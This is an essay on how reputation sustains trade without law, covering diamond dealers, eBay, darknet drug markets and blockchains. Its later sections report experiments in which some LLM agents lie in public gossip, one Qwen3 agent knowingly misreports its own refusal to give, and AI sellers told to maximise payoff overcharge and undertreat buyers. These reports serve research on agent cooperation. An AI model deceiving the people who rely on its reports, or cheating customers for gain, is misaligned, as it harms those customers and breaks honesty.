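A commercial reputation can also exist without a shared religion. Comparing dealers who follow the same rules but have different ties outside work would help show what community adds, and the arrival of Indian dealers allows a rough comparison. Richman reports that by 2006 about 15 per cent of the New York club's members were Indian, up from 2 per cent in the late 1980s. A disproportionate number were Jains from Palanpur, a religious minority with strong ethnic ties and a tradition of family business. *Precious Resolution*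 (2017), an interview study of Jain diamond merchants, describes how they too arbitrate among themselves.

The most successful newcomers, the Palanpuris, came from another close-knit religious community, which suggests that bourse rules alone were not enough. But Richman himself also points to their inherited skill in cutting diamonds and India's low wages, and he reports that India polished nine out of ten diamonds sold each year. Lower costs might have brought them success even if they had been no more trustworthy than anyone else.

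The stronger evidence for Richman's explanation is that dealers entrusted fortunes in diamonds to people with modest incomes. The threat of expulsion could deter a wealthy sightholder who expected decades of profitable trade, but the example of the broker shows that it could not deter everyone who handled the stones. Conscience and fear of prison may also have kept the lower-paid people honest, so this evidence doesn't show how much community ties contributed.

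### How trust declined

Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that trust among dealers has eroded in recent years and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Dealers had long complained about declining trust. In 1989 an elderly Israeli dealer told Bernstein that when he entered the business, decent people took honesty for granted, but now dealers were honest because it was good for profits. Such memories may make the past look better than it was, and reports of particular disputes show more clearly what could go wrong.

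One dispute tested the bourses' promise to enforce each other's rulings. In March 2008 the New York club ruled against members of the Israeli exchange, in their absence, in a case about a debt to a New York member. One of the Israelis told IDEX Online that he learned of the ruling 12 days later. The club said it had faxed him in January, refusing to postpone the hearing until after Passover, but he said he never received the fax. The bourses failed to settle the dispute among themselves, and it became public. According to IDEX Online, both sides then went to a New York state court, one to have the award confirmed and the other to have it cancelled.

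Secrecy may also have kept dealers from learning about a fraud. Dealers rely on certificates from the Gemological Institute of America (GIA), which grade a stone's quality. An IDEX Online columnist wrote that the New York club's arbitrators had heard details of a scheme to get better certificates through bribery well before the scandal became public. His sources at the club initially said there had been a complaint but no full arbitration. If his account is right, the arbitrators settled a dispute between two partners while other dealers kept trusting the certificates.

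The industry tried to restore confidence in arbitration. In Israel, it decided that a retired judge should preside over cases worth $400,000 or more. Shmuel Schnitzer, the chairman of the Israel Diamond Institute, told the trade magazine JCK that people would feel justice was being done if the person in charge was completely neutral. A lawyer quoted in the same report praised the New York club for "restoring credibility" to its tribunal.

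Other cases suggest that dealers had trouble identifying bad risks. JCK's *New York Diamond Company Sued* describes a lawsuit by dealers who said that a New York firm had taken diamonds on credit and then refused to pay for or return them. They claimed that it owed money to at least 45 other dealers. If so, many of its creditors probably didn't know how much it had borrowed from the others. A reputation for paying on time is a poor guide to whether a dealer has recently taken on far more debt than he can repay.

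National Jeweler's *12 Charged in $9M Diamond District Scam* (2017) reports that federal authorities charged 12 men with cheating dealers out of more than $9 million in goods. The men allegedly used bad cheques, forged documents and false references. Checking a stranger's references doesn't help if the people vouching for him are part of the fraud, and a bourse can't expel someone who never joined it. In such cases the trade depends on the police and the criminal courts.

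These cases suggest that some people got stones on credit despite the trade's well-known word-of-mouth network. They are allegations, though, and there are too few of them to show that fraud became more common.

The mix of people in the trade was also changing. Bernstein had already noticed that younger dealers often wrote down the terms of a deal because they knew their partners less well. The Orthodox Jewish and Jain communities could each discipline their own members but had weak control over deals between the two, because a rabbinical court has no power over a Jain and a Jain family's disapproval may mean little to an Orthodox dealer. The bourses could cover those deals, but they had fewer ways to punish a cheat than his own community did. Bernstein reported that the federation was considering a computer database of arbitration rulings and a requirement that every bourse have a fax machine,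 both of which would have helped news travel between strangers.

### De Beers changes its policy

The state played a limited part in the diamond trade, but De Beers, a private monopolist, had done much to hold the system together. According to Bernstein, it used its market power to support the federation's efforts to create new bourses. Dealers in new cutting centres learned that a steady supply of rough diamonds depended on their willingness to organise a bourse, set up arbitration and answer claims before the federation's board. De Beers could also give better boxes to sightholders who followed its rules.

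That monopoly weakened. *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Today's Diamond Industry* (2005) puts De Beers's share of the market for rough diamonds at about 80 per cent by value as recently as 1993. Richman put its control of supply at about 65 per cent by 2006. In 2001 De Beers changed how it chose its sightholders, under a programme called Supplier of Choice. JCK reports that the company encouraged them to bypass dealers and sell directly to retailers. The president of a West Coast diamond club complained that sightholders had become reluctant to sell to small dealers, and charged high prices when they did. The same report also lists the internet and the consolidation of retailers among the reasons for the dealers' problems.

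Dealers' margins had been shrinking even before this. Bernstein describes how GIA certificates let people with little expertise trade in polished stones, while retailers could look up what the stones were worth in Rapaport's list. Prices fell, and manufacturers were squeezed between De Beers's fixed prices for rough diamonds and growing competition to sell polished ones. Later comments from Rapaport's company were bleaker. Its *Industry Analysis* says that Supplier of Choice was helping to force many small and medium-sized wholesalers out of business. *Market Correction*, also from the company, says that manufacturers could no longer make a profit, and blames excessive lending for pushing up the price of rough diamonds. The company has its own interests in the trade and some dealers blamed it for their losses, so these comments are not neutral evidence, but the complaint about margins matches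 Bernstein's earlier account.

The squeeze has since affected sightholders too. Biesheuvel (2026) reports that De Beers planned to cut their number from around 70 to between 45 and 50 for the contract period starting on 1 July 2026. He describes an industry hurt by a post-pandemic slump, weaker Chinese demand for luxury goods and competition from synthetic diamonds. De Beers had also made controversial side deals that gave some buyers discounts of up to 20 per cent.

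### What expulsion costs in a shrinking trade

Shrinking profits can weaken the threat of expulsion even if the bourses enforce their rules as strictly as before. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, a trader could gain an extra 30 by cheating, but total exclusion would cost him 90, the present value of earning 10 in every later period. Suppose a diamond dealer earns only 3 per period. If he cheats, the club still puts up his picture and every other dealer still refuses to trade with him, but he loses only 27, which is less than the 30 he gains.

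Profits don't have to fall this far before the threat fails. What matters is what the dealer expects to earn in future:

| Expected profit from honest trade | Present cost of total exclusion | Is a gain of 30 worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every later period | 90 | No |
| 10 now, then a tenth less each period | About 43 | No |
| 10 now, then a fifth less each period | About 26 | Yes |
| 3 in every later period | 27 | Yes |

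The dealer in the third row still makes as much money as the one in the first. But if he expects his profits to shrink by a fifth each period, he already has a reason to take the stones and disappear. A dealer who expects steady profits but thinks he has a one-in-five chance each period of being forced out of business has the same reason. Either dealer may have a perfect record, so a lender can't detect the risk from his reputation.

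Direct sales to retailers also weaken the threat of expulsion. A dealer who can do half his business outside the bourses, with customers who never hear about his default, has less to lose, like the London lame ducks who could still trade outside Jonathan's. If the dealer earns 6 per period, expulsion costs him only 27, which is too little to deter him.

As profits fall, a dealer's concern for his son's career may stop deterring him from cheating sooner than concern for his own would. Suppose a dealer is about to retire and cares half as much about his son's future profits as about his own. If the son expects to earn 10 per period in the business, its value to the father is 45, so he won't cheat to gain 30. If the son expects only 6, the business is worth 54 to the son but 27 to the father, who would be tempted to cheat. A younger dealer with the same prospects as the son would still be honest.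 If the son leaves the diamond trade, the father has no business reputation to protect on his behalf.

Ties outside the trade give a dealer more reason to stay honest when profits fall. If cheating would also lose him friendships and community standing worth 20, he stays honest until his profit drops to about 1 per period. Richman's theory implies that, as margins shrink, dealers without strong community ties should be the first to default. Comparing defaults across groups of dealers could test this.

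When sellers see that buyers have less to lose, they can protect themselves by demanding cash or offering less credit. This hurts honest dealers too, because they can no longer buy enough stones to keep their cutters busy. Their profits then fall more, which further weakens the threat of expulsion.

Synthetic, or lab-grown, diamonds add to the temptation by making some thefts easier to hide. Fortune's *New York diamond dealer indicted in scheme to swindle dealers* (2024) reports charges against a Manhattan dealer with a history of gemstone fraud. Prosecutors said he invited reputable dealers to his store and swapped their diamonds for lab-grown fakes, taking nearly half a million dollars' worth of stones, including two worth $185,000 and $75,000. If the charges are true, his history of fraud had not stopped other dealers from bringing him their stones.

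Benham thinks cheap technology for identifying individual diamonds could reduce the trade's dependence on family and religious ties. Thieves would find it harder to sell stones that any buyer could recognise as stolen, and courts could establish who owned them. The identification would have to be hard to forge, because prosecutors said that each of the fakes in the Manhattan case carried a forged GIA laser inscription.

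## Online markets between strangers since the 1990s

Diamond dealers heard about a defaulter from colleagues or saw his picture on the wall of a bourse, while buyers on the auction website eBay could look up a stranger's record before they bid. After each sale, buyer and seller could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative and add a one-line comment. eBay subtracted the number of people who had rated a seller negatively from the number who had rated him positively, and displayed the result beside each of the seller's listings.

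In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) explain why ratings can serve larger groups than gossip can. Gossip loses detail as it spreads, different listeners hear different versions, and every telling takes effort. A website can add up ratings with almost no effort and show everybody the same total. Under the honesty condition described earlier, a cheater loses more when a larger share of his future partners refuse him. If everyone can see his rating, that share need not fall as the group grows.

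Ratings still depend on buyers who bother to leave them. Resnick and Zeckhauser found in an earlier study that half of eBay's buyers did so, although they gained nothing by it, and that sellers received negative ratings only 1 per cent of the time. Some dissatisfied buyers may have kept quiet. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) reports that eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, urged users to give negative ratings when sellers deserved them. Users apparently feared getting one in return. After one sale went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked him not to leave a negative comment. The seller clearly cared about his rating, but later buyers would not have learned about the problem from it.

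### What a good record is worth

Sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions or offer better goods, so their higher prices don't prove that buyers pay for the rating. Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the rating from these other differences. One of them, John Swanson, was an established postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no ratings. He offered the two lots in different weeks on the same terms, and gave all buyers the same service.

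The analysis covered 198 pairs, leaving out two that Swanson had mistakenly given unequal starting prices. He sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his usual name and 56 per cent of those listed under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 per cent more, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 per cent less to 19 per cent more.

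Past customers may also explain part of the difference. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment made up 24 per cent of bidders on the lots he listed under his usual name, counting each bidder once per lot, but 11 per cent on the other lots. They may have trusted him because of their own dealings with him, regardless of his public score.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new sellers and gave them one or two negative ratings. Over another 35 pairs, these sellers did about as well as new sellers with clean records. Buyers had reason to take more notice, because in eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings had trouble in 2.5 per cent of their sales if they also had one neutral or negative rating, compared with 0.7 per cent if they had none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score and never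 clicked through to the details. A seller with 14 positive ratings and one negative has a score of 13, the same as a seller with 13 positive ratings and no negatives. The economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003.

A premium of 8.1 per cent seems enough to deter a dealer from theft, because a lost reputation is slow to rebuild. Suppose he sells 30 lots of postcards a week at $15 each and earns an extra $37 a week from his good name. If he takes a week's payments and keeps the postcards, which he could resell for $10 a lot, he gains $300. He would lose that much after just over eight weeks without the premium. In the experiment, the new names received up to 17 positive ratings in twelve weeks, with no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, although a dealer with more sales would collect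 ratings faster.

Traders on eBay had other protections besides ratings. By custom the buyer paid first, so sellers risked little and hardly needed to check a buyer's record. Buyers could use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive, but few did. eBay pursued fraud but did not otherwise penalize a bad record. Few people would sue over $15 worth of postcards, but a seller who defrauded hundreds of buyers risked prosecution. The evidence from eBay therefore can't show whether ratings would be enough without the law.

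### Markets where nobody can sue

Illegal markets are a harder test of private ordering than legal ones. Silk Road, which operated from February 2011 to October 2013, was the largest anonymous online market for illegal drugs. A buyer who paid and received nothing couldn't sue, and he usually had no idea who had cheated him. Zajacz (2017) describes how the site's administrator, known as Dread Pirate Roberts, borrowed methods from legitimate online shops and tried to protect buyers and sellers from each other while hiding from the state.

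Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, analysed transactions in an online drug market. They found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold their drugs faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. They argue that a market can become orderly even if its traders share neither legal institutions nor social ties. *Reputation in the Internet Black Market*, which used cannabis listings from November 2013 to October 2014, calls reputation a "sufficient self-enforcement mechanism". Prices can't establish that it is sufficient, because a higher price gives a seller a reason to be honest but doesn't reveal how many buyers were cheated.

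Later evidence on prices is weaker. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, studied 10,465 sales by 82 sellers on Silk Road 3.1, a later market, between January 2017 and February 2018. After allowing for lasting differences between sellers, they found that the share of five-star ratings had no overall effect on price. On average, sellers received five stars for 87 per cent of their sales, so buyers may have learned little from the ratings.

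Holtkamp and colleagues did find that ratings mattered more for drugs such as heroin than for prescription drugs, whose markings buyers could check in photographs. Similarly, grain traders relied less on reputation than cotton traders because grain was easier to grade. But about nine in ten sales were of non-prescription drugs, so the finding is hard to reconcile with the lack of an overall effect. Holtkamp and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies and found that good ratings raised prices on average, though 41 per cent of the studies showed no effect or a negative one. Good ratings usually seem to be worth something to sellers, but researchers can't yet say how much they will raise prices in a given market.

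### The operator who holds the money

AlphaBay, another drug market, combined ratings with escrow. The buyer paid the market, which passed the money to the seller once the buyer confirmed delivery. If the buyer didn't confirm it, the market settled the dispute. *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) examined 466,714 sales there between March 2015 and January 2017. Sellers offered escrow on about 80 per cent of their listings and demanded payment in advance on the rest. Many sellers had reason to avoid escrow, because it delayed their payment in a volatile currency and a buyer could refuse to release the money.

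Andrei and colleagues compared listings that the same seller had posted at about the same time. Listings with escrow made 5.4 fewer sales than those without, when the average listing made about 15. Escrow increased sales only for purchases above roughly $1,100. The honesty condition helps to explain this. On a small order, a well-rated seller would lose more from a bad rating than he could gain by keeping the money. On a large enough order, the gain could exceed the value of his account plus his $300 deposit with the market.

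Andrei and colleagues suggest that escrow may also have discouraged trust between buyers and sellers, since buyers left warmer comments after paying in advance. Alternatively, sellers may have dropped escrow from the products they expected to sell best, in which case escrow did not cause the lower sales.

Escrow protects a buyer from the seller, but it leaves both exposed to the market's operator, who is also anonymous and can close the site and keep every deposit. Traders call this an exit scam. Suppose a market sells $1 million worth of drugs a week, the operator takes 4 per cent, and payments stay in escrow for two weeks. He earns $40,000 a week and holds $2 million in deposits, so he does better to disappear unless he expects the market to last at least another 50 weeks. Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020), in *Reputation transferability across contexts*, report that such markets rarely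 operate for more than a year. The operator has more reason to stay if he expects sales to grow and less if he fears a police raid.

A central record-keeper solves the problem of spreading news but creates a new commitment problem, because traders need some assurance that the record-keeper will stay honest. The judge in Milgrom, North and Weingast's model could extort bribes, but he did not hold the merchants' money. eBay's users had less to fear from eBay because the courts could reach the company's owners and assets. Courts can support a legal market in this way even if no buyer ever sues a seller.

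The operator also controls the sellers' reputations. Before Silk Road 3.1 opened, its administrators deleted all accounts and records, including ratings sellers had earned on the previous version of the site. When a market closes, many of its users move to another, where a seller's old ratings help him only if buyers can tell he is the same person. A seller who expects to lose his rating soon has less reason to protect it.

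### The price of a new name

Zajacz argues that the anonymity that hid Silk Road's traders from the police also made it hard to impose rules on them. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, show that free new names harm even honest people, because traders must treat every newcomer with suspicion and offer him the bad terms described earlier. They also prove that in a large group whose members sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement can achieve much more cooperation. Swanson faced such terms whenever he sold postcards under a new name, although he was as honest as before. An entry fee would let traders trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out honest people who expected to gain little from the market. Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that gives each person one permanent name in each market without revealing who he is.

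### What a program can enforce

Some designers have tried to do without the operator. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check, so no single person can rewrite it. It can store smart contracts, programs that make a payment automatically when certain conditions are met. In *The past, present, and future of polycentric legal order*, Murtazashvili, Palida and Madison (2026) compare this system with medieval merchant law. Merchant courts interpreted flexible customs after a dispute arose, whereas the designers of smart contracts try to prevent disputes by writing precise rules in advance.

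Computer programs work well for enforcing some deals between strangers. If two people want to swap one digital currency for another, a program can take a deposit from each and complete the swap only when both deposits have arrived. Neither can take the other's money without handing over their own, so they don't need to know each other's names or records. The program solves their commitment problem because it controls everything they have promised to hand over.

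If one trader is selling postcards, the program controls only the money. If it pays only after the buyer confirms that the cards have arrived, the buyer could keep them and refuse to confirm. If it pays automatically after two weeks, the seller could post an empty box. The two could agree to use an oracle, a service that supplies the program with facts about the outside world, but they would have to trust whoever runs it not to take a bribe from either side. Otherwise a cheated buyer may have to go to court, if he can find the seller. Murtazashvili and colleagues conclude that the importance of both merchant law and blockchains depends on how they interact with governments. This fits the history of the medieval fairs, where public officials ran the courts.

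Precise rules can also contain mistakes. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, and began to drain its money. The code allowed the withdrawals and the fund's rules offered no remedy, so people had to decide whether this was theft. After a long argument, most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the record that reversed the transfers. Murtazashvili and colleagues liken this to merchants turning to a court when custom didn't settle a dispute, although many of those who decided this case had their own money at stake.

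## Experiments with reputation among AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent that shops for someone could read a seller's ratings as easily as an eBay user can. Since 2024 researchers have had language models play games with one another to test whether they act on such information, and whether they behave better when others can learn what they did. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was the starting point. It showed that agents could come to help one another in a donation game through cultural evolution, in which later players adopt successful strategies.

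Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that that result depended on favourable starting conditions, and that the study covered few models and gave agents central access to information about one another's dealings. The game also had a known end, so a purely selfish player had no reason to help. In a 2025 study by Ren and colleagues, agents used gossip and reputation scores to decide whether to keep their ties with others, but the experimenters had placed altruists among them. Zhu and colleagues told every agent to be selfish and used gossip in place of the central information.

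### Nine agents and a public log

In each round of Zhu and colleagues' game, two of nine agents meet. One, the donor, decides whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 5. Every pair meets exactly once over 36 rounds, so no agent can directly return a favour or punish a refusal. Each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times, and ends up with 16 if every donor always gives and 0 if none ever does.

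In the runs with gossip, the recipient then posted a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent could read the whole log. The instructions described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and set the discount factor at 0.99. The table shows how often donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip, no end announced | Gossip, no end announced | Gossip, end after 36 rounds announced |
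|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

When the game had no announced end, gossip increased giving in all eight models. The averages for Gemini and Qwen3 have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points because their five runs varied widely. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

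The last two columns are for games of the same length, because Zhu and colleagues stopped the game described as endless after 36 rounds. The difference in wording alone cut o4-mini's rate of giving from 98 per cent to 2. GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time in both games. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the four models they class as reasoning models help when it benefits them, while some chat models help even when it doesn't. Earlier work by Piedrahita and colleagues had suggested that better reasoning simply makes models more selfish.

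The effect of gossip also varied between games. LLaMA 4 Maverick gave 94 per cent of the time in the donation game but cooperated 17 per cent of the time in a five-agent prisoner's dilemma. In a trust game, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

### When a selfish agent should give

Zhu and colleagues also worked out what selfish players should do. If everyone knows which round is the last, the donor in that round gains nothing by giving. The donor in the round before then can't expect a reward either, and so on back to the first round. Without gossip, nobody has a reason to help even in an endless game, because only the recipient learns what the donor did and the two never meet again.

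With gossip and no last round, donors can refuse anyone whom a recipient has reported for not giving. In the model, agents alternate between the two roles. If giving costs c, receiving brings b and the discount factor is d, an agent who always gives can expect

−c + db − d²c + d³b − … = (db − c)/(1 − d²).

An agent who refuses to give gets nothing from then on. Giving is therefore worthwhile if d is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a group in which nobody ever gives is also stable.

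Their proof, which assumes that recipients report only whether the donor gave, overlooks one case. Suppose Emma, who has always given, is now the donor and meets Max, who has refused to give. If she refuses him, as the strategy requires, he will report that she didn't give, and she will lose all later help. She does better to give up 1 and keep her good name. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody punishes Max. Wolitzky described the same weakness in records that show only what a person did. A message explaining why Emma refused would solve the problem, and the agents in the experiment were free to write one.

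A selfish agent should give nothing when the discount factor is below 0.2, and the models' behaviour partly matched this threshold. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the DeepSeek reasoning model gave 80 per cent of the time at a discount factor of 0.5 and never at 0.1, while o4-mini gave 97 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 1 per cent at 0.1. GPT-4o Mini gave every time at both values, and Kimi-K2 still gave about half the time at 0.1.

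The instructions may have helped produce these results. In the runs with gossip, donors read in the instructions that the recipient's message would stay in the log and might affect how others treated them later. This hint contains most of the argument for giving, so comparing runs with and without gossip doesn't separate the effect of the gossip from the effect of the hint. The main runs also included advice on how to find an equilibrium. Removing this advice made no difference to the DeepSeek reasoning model, but Kimi-K2's rate of giving fell from 73 to 46 per cent and Gemini's rose from 60 to 91 per cent.

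### Labels, lies and free punishment

To test whether the wording of the gossip mattered, Zhu and colleagues let recipients post only a 1 or a 0. When the instructions didn't explain the digits, o4-mini gave 20 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent when the instructions explained that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's argument that a boycott needs a shared standard. (Hadfield also worked on this study.) But even with the explanation, Qwen3 gave 36 per cent of the time, down from 69 per cent when agents could write full messages.

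Some of the messages were false. One Qwen3 agent received a donation, reported that the donor had refused, and advised everyone to stop helping the donor. A Gemini agent praised a donor that had given nothing. When Zhu and colleagues added two agents that never gave, praised each other and slandered the rest, the ordinary agents still earned more on average with most models.

Letting donors report their own actions caused more trouble. The DeepSeek reasoning model still gave every time and always reported it truthfully. Qwen3's rate of giving fell from 69 per cent to zero, and only 36 per cent of its reports were true. One Qwen3 agent wrote that the recipient would contradict its lie, but that others might not know whom to believe in the first round.

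The agents in this game could punish without giving anything up. Sending messages was free, and a donor who refused to help saved 1, whereas the bystander in the earlier example gave up a deal worth 10. The experimenters also gave each agent a name, such as John or Kate, which it kept throughout. The experiment therefore can't show whether agents would punish at a loss to themselves, or how gossip works without persistent identity.

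### Public reviews and private memories

Zhu and colleagues also set up a market with six sellers and six buyers. A buyer could order a customised product for 3 or a standard one for 1, and the seller secretly chose high or low quality. High quality cost the seller 1 more. On a customised order, an honest seller earned 2 and a cheat earned 3, while the buyer gained 3 from a good product and nothing from a bad one. No buyer met the same seller twice, but buyers could post public reviews.

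When the DeepSeek reasoning model played both buyers and sellers, reviews increased how often sellers chose high quality from 11 to 99 per cent of the time, and how often buyers ordered the customised product from 8 to 95 per cent. With o4-mini, reviews made buyers much more willing to order the customised product, but sellers supplied high quality about as often as they did without reviews. GPT-4o Mini earned no more with reviews than without them. Again, buyers lost nothing by punishing a seller they distrusted, because they could order the standard product, which earned them 1 even if the quality was low.

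These buyers knew what quality they had received, but a car owner often can't tell whether she needed the repair she paid for. Erlei and Meub (2026) studied this kind of market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem, and only the sellers knew which. A major treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem, while a minor treatment cost 2 and solved only the minor one. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer, and she could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market.

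A seller could cheat by giving a minor treatment for a serious problem (undertreatment), giving a major treatment for a minor problem (overtreatment), or charging for a major treatment after giving a minor one (overcharging). Erlei and Meub told some sellers to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and some to maximise their combined payoff with the buyer. They gave other sellers no objective.

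In half of these markets, sellers kept the same labels, such as "Player A1", so buyers could recognise them. In the other half, Erlei and Meub shuffled the labels every round. Buyers saw only their own past dealings and could not warn one another, so fixed labels allowed bilateral but not multilateral punishment.

The table compares the results with those of people who played almost the same game in an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

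| Sellers | Undertreatment, labels shuffled | Undertreatment, labels fixed | Overcharging, labels shuffled | Overcharging, labels fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated objective | 99.8% | 86.7% | 61.5% | 100% |
| AI, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| AI, fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 20.6% |
| AI, total payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |

The objective in the prompt affected the AI sellers' behaviour far more than the labels did. One sentence about fairness or total payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, which was almost universal among the other AI sellers. Human sellers undertreated at a rate between those of the two AI groups, and they cheated less in both ways when buyers could recognise them.

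Erlei and Meub also analysed what the AI sellers intended to do for every buyer, including buyers who went elsewhere. Among sellers who maximised total payoff, fixed labels lowered intended undertreatment by about 7 percentage points and intended overcharging by about 12, but raised intended overtreatment by about 11. Among sellers told to be fair, intended overtreatment rose by about 22 points. These figures don't always match those in the table. For example, fixed labels slightly lowered intended overcharging among sellers without an objective, but the table shows a large increase.

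Reputation did little here partly because buyers failed to use it. A buyer whose problem remained unsolved could be certain that the seller had undertreated her. Yet when selfish sellers had fixed labels, buyers kept buying from them once prices had fallen far enough. The four buyers together earned about 55 dollars over 16 rounds, when they could have earned 102 by staying out, which would also have punished the sellers. Switching to another seller would have achieved little, since almost all of them cheated.

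The announced end may also explain part of the result. Erlei and Meub point out that, by the argument from the last round, private reputations should not keep selfish sellers honest in a game of 16 rounds. But people also knew when the game would end, and they still cheated less when they had fixed labels.

The two markets are not enough evidence to conclude that public reviews work and private memories don't, because the markets also used different models, one had an announced end, and buyers could see the quality in only one of them. Adding public reviews to Erlei and Meub's market would be a better test.

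A binding rule worked better than reputation in one respect. Erlei and Meub also ran markets that lasted a single round. With no rules, buyers avoided all sellers except those who maximised total payoff, who set prices so low that they lost money. When the rules forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part, though selfish sellers still overcharged. The experimenters' program enforced this rule perfectly, which a court could not do.

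### Learning to earn a good name

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of advice about reputations, so their cooperation in these games may come partly from that advice. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that had not learned from human writing. These networks received no instructions in words and learned only by adjusting their behaviour to increase their reward.

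The agent played a donation game in which it could give any amount between 0 and 1, and recipients rated donors on the same scale. A donor gives up some of its payoff immediately but benefits only later, when another agent reads the recipient's rating and rewards the donor. Under standard training methods, agents learn by trying actions and receiving rewards, and this delay makes it hard to connect a reward with the gift that led to it. In Lin and colleagues' main test, agents trained with two such methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

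In Lin and colleagues' method, an agent observes how others rate and give, builds a model of each of them, and uses calculus to work out how a small change in its own conduct would affect its later payoff. Suppose it gives 0.1 more, which raises its rating by 0.2, and the better rating brings it later gifts worth 0.3. It gains 0.2 overall, so it learns to give more. It learns how to rate others by the same method.

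In the main test, the agent faced one partner who never gave and another who gave more when both of them had good reputations. It earned 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought. This fell to 79 per cent when each pair could meet only once, so that reputation was the only link between one deal and the next. The agent still adjusted its gifts to the recipient's reputation, but it now gave every donor the same rating. It had learned to protect its own reputation without giving others useful information about donors. If every member of a group rated this way, nobody could identify a cheat from the ratings.

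As in Zhu and colleagues' game, refusing to give saved the agent money, and it could not change its identity. It was also the only agent that learned; the others followed fixed rules, some of which already rewarded a good reputation. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learning agents developed cooperation only when the experimenters added either fixed-strategy agents or an extra reward. Training of this kind can teach a newcomer to fit into a group that already rewards good conduct, but it doesn't explain how the group came to reward it, a question that Ellickson's study of the ranchers also left open.

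## Whether markets of AI agents would meet the conditions

In the gossip experiments, researchers supplied fixed names and a public log. A real market of AI agents would have to create its own, and refusing a deal there can cost an agent's user a profit. The table compares how human groups met the conditions for private ordering with what would help or hinder AI agents.

| Condition | Human example | What would help AI agents | What would hinder them |
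|---|---|---|---|
| Shared news | Letters carried gossip slowly between Maghribi ports | Any agent can consult a central record in seconds | Entries may be missing or fake |
| A shared definition of cheating | Cotton arbitrators applied precise rules | A program applies a precise rule the same way every time | Much of what agents sell, such as advice, has no exact test |
| Persistent identity | Diamond bourses displayed a defaulter's picture | A register can give each agent a permanent number | Its owner can start a copy under a new number |
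| Exit costs | Ranching families could not take their land with them | A market can demand a deposit | Without a deposit, an agent may leave nothing behind |
| Patience | Diamond dealers hoped to pass their business to their children | Software doesn't grow old | Its owner may replace it next week |
| A closed group | London stockbrokers voted on applicants | Software can turn away anyone who has not registered | Open registers admit everyone |
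| A motive to punish | Maghribi merchants had to pay a known cheat more | Designers can program agents to refuse cheats | Users lose money when their agents turn down good deals |

AI agents could meet some of these conditions better than any human group. A merchant in Fustat learned of a theft in Palermo only if somebody wrote to him and the ship carrying the letter arrived. Half of eBay's buyers left no rating. A market for AI agents could log every deal automatically, and an agent could check the log before each deal with almost no effort. The market could also enforce the boycott through its payment software, which would block an agent's payments once a panel had ruled against it. The punishment would then not depend on other traders choosing to give up profitable deals.

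AI agents may also be able to read each other's programs before they trade. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes work showing that this can produce cooperation even in a single encounter. Suppose two agents run the same program, which tells each to deal honestly if the other's program is identical and to cheat otherwise. Both then deal honestly. An owner who alters his agent's program to make it cheat gains nothing, because the other agent detects the change and cheats too. But each side needs proof that the program it reads is the one that will run. The method also suits simple programs better than large language models, because how those models work is still largely a mystery, as Hadfield and Koh note.

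### A public record in practice

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give AI agents a shared record that no single company controls. *AgentValve* (2026) still describes it as a proposed standard, although it has been in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Its identity register gives each agent a token linked to a file that describes the agent's services. Its reputation register holds client feedback as a number, with labels for what the number measures. A validation register is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work.

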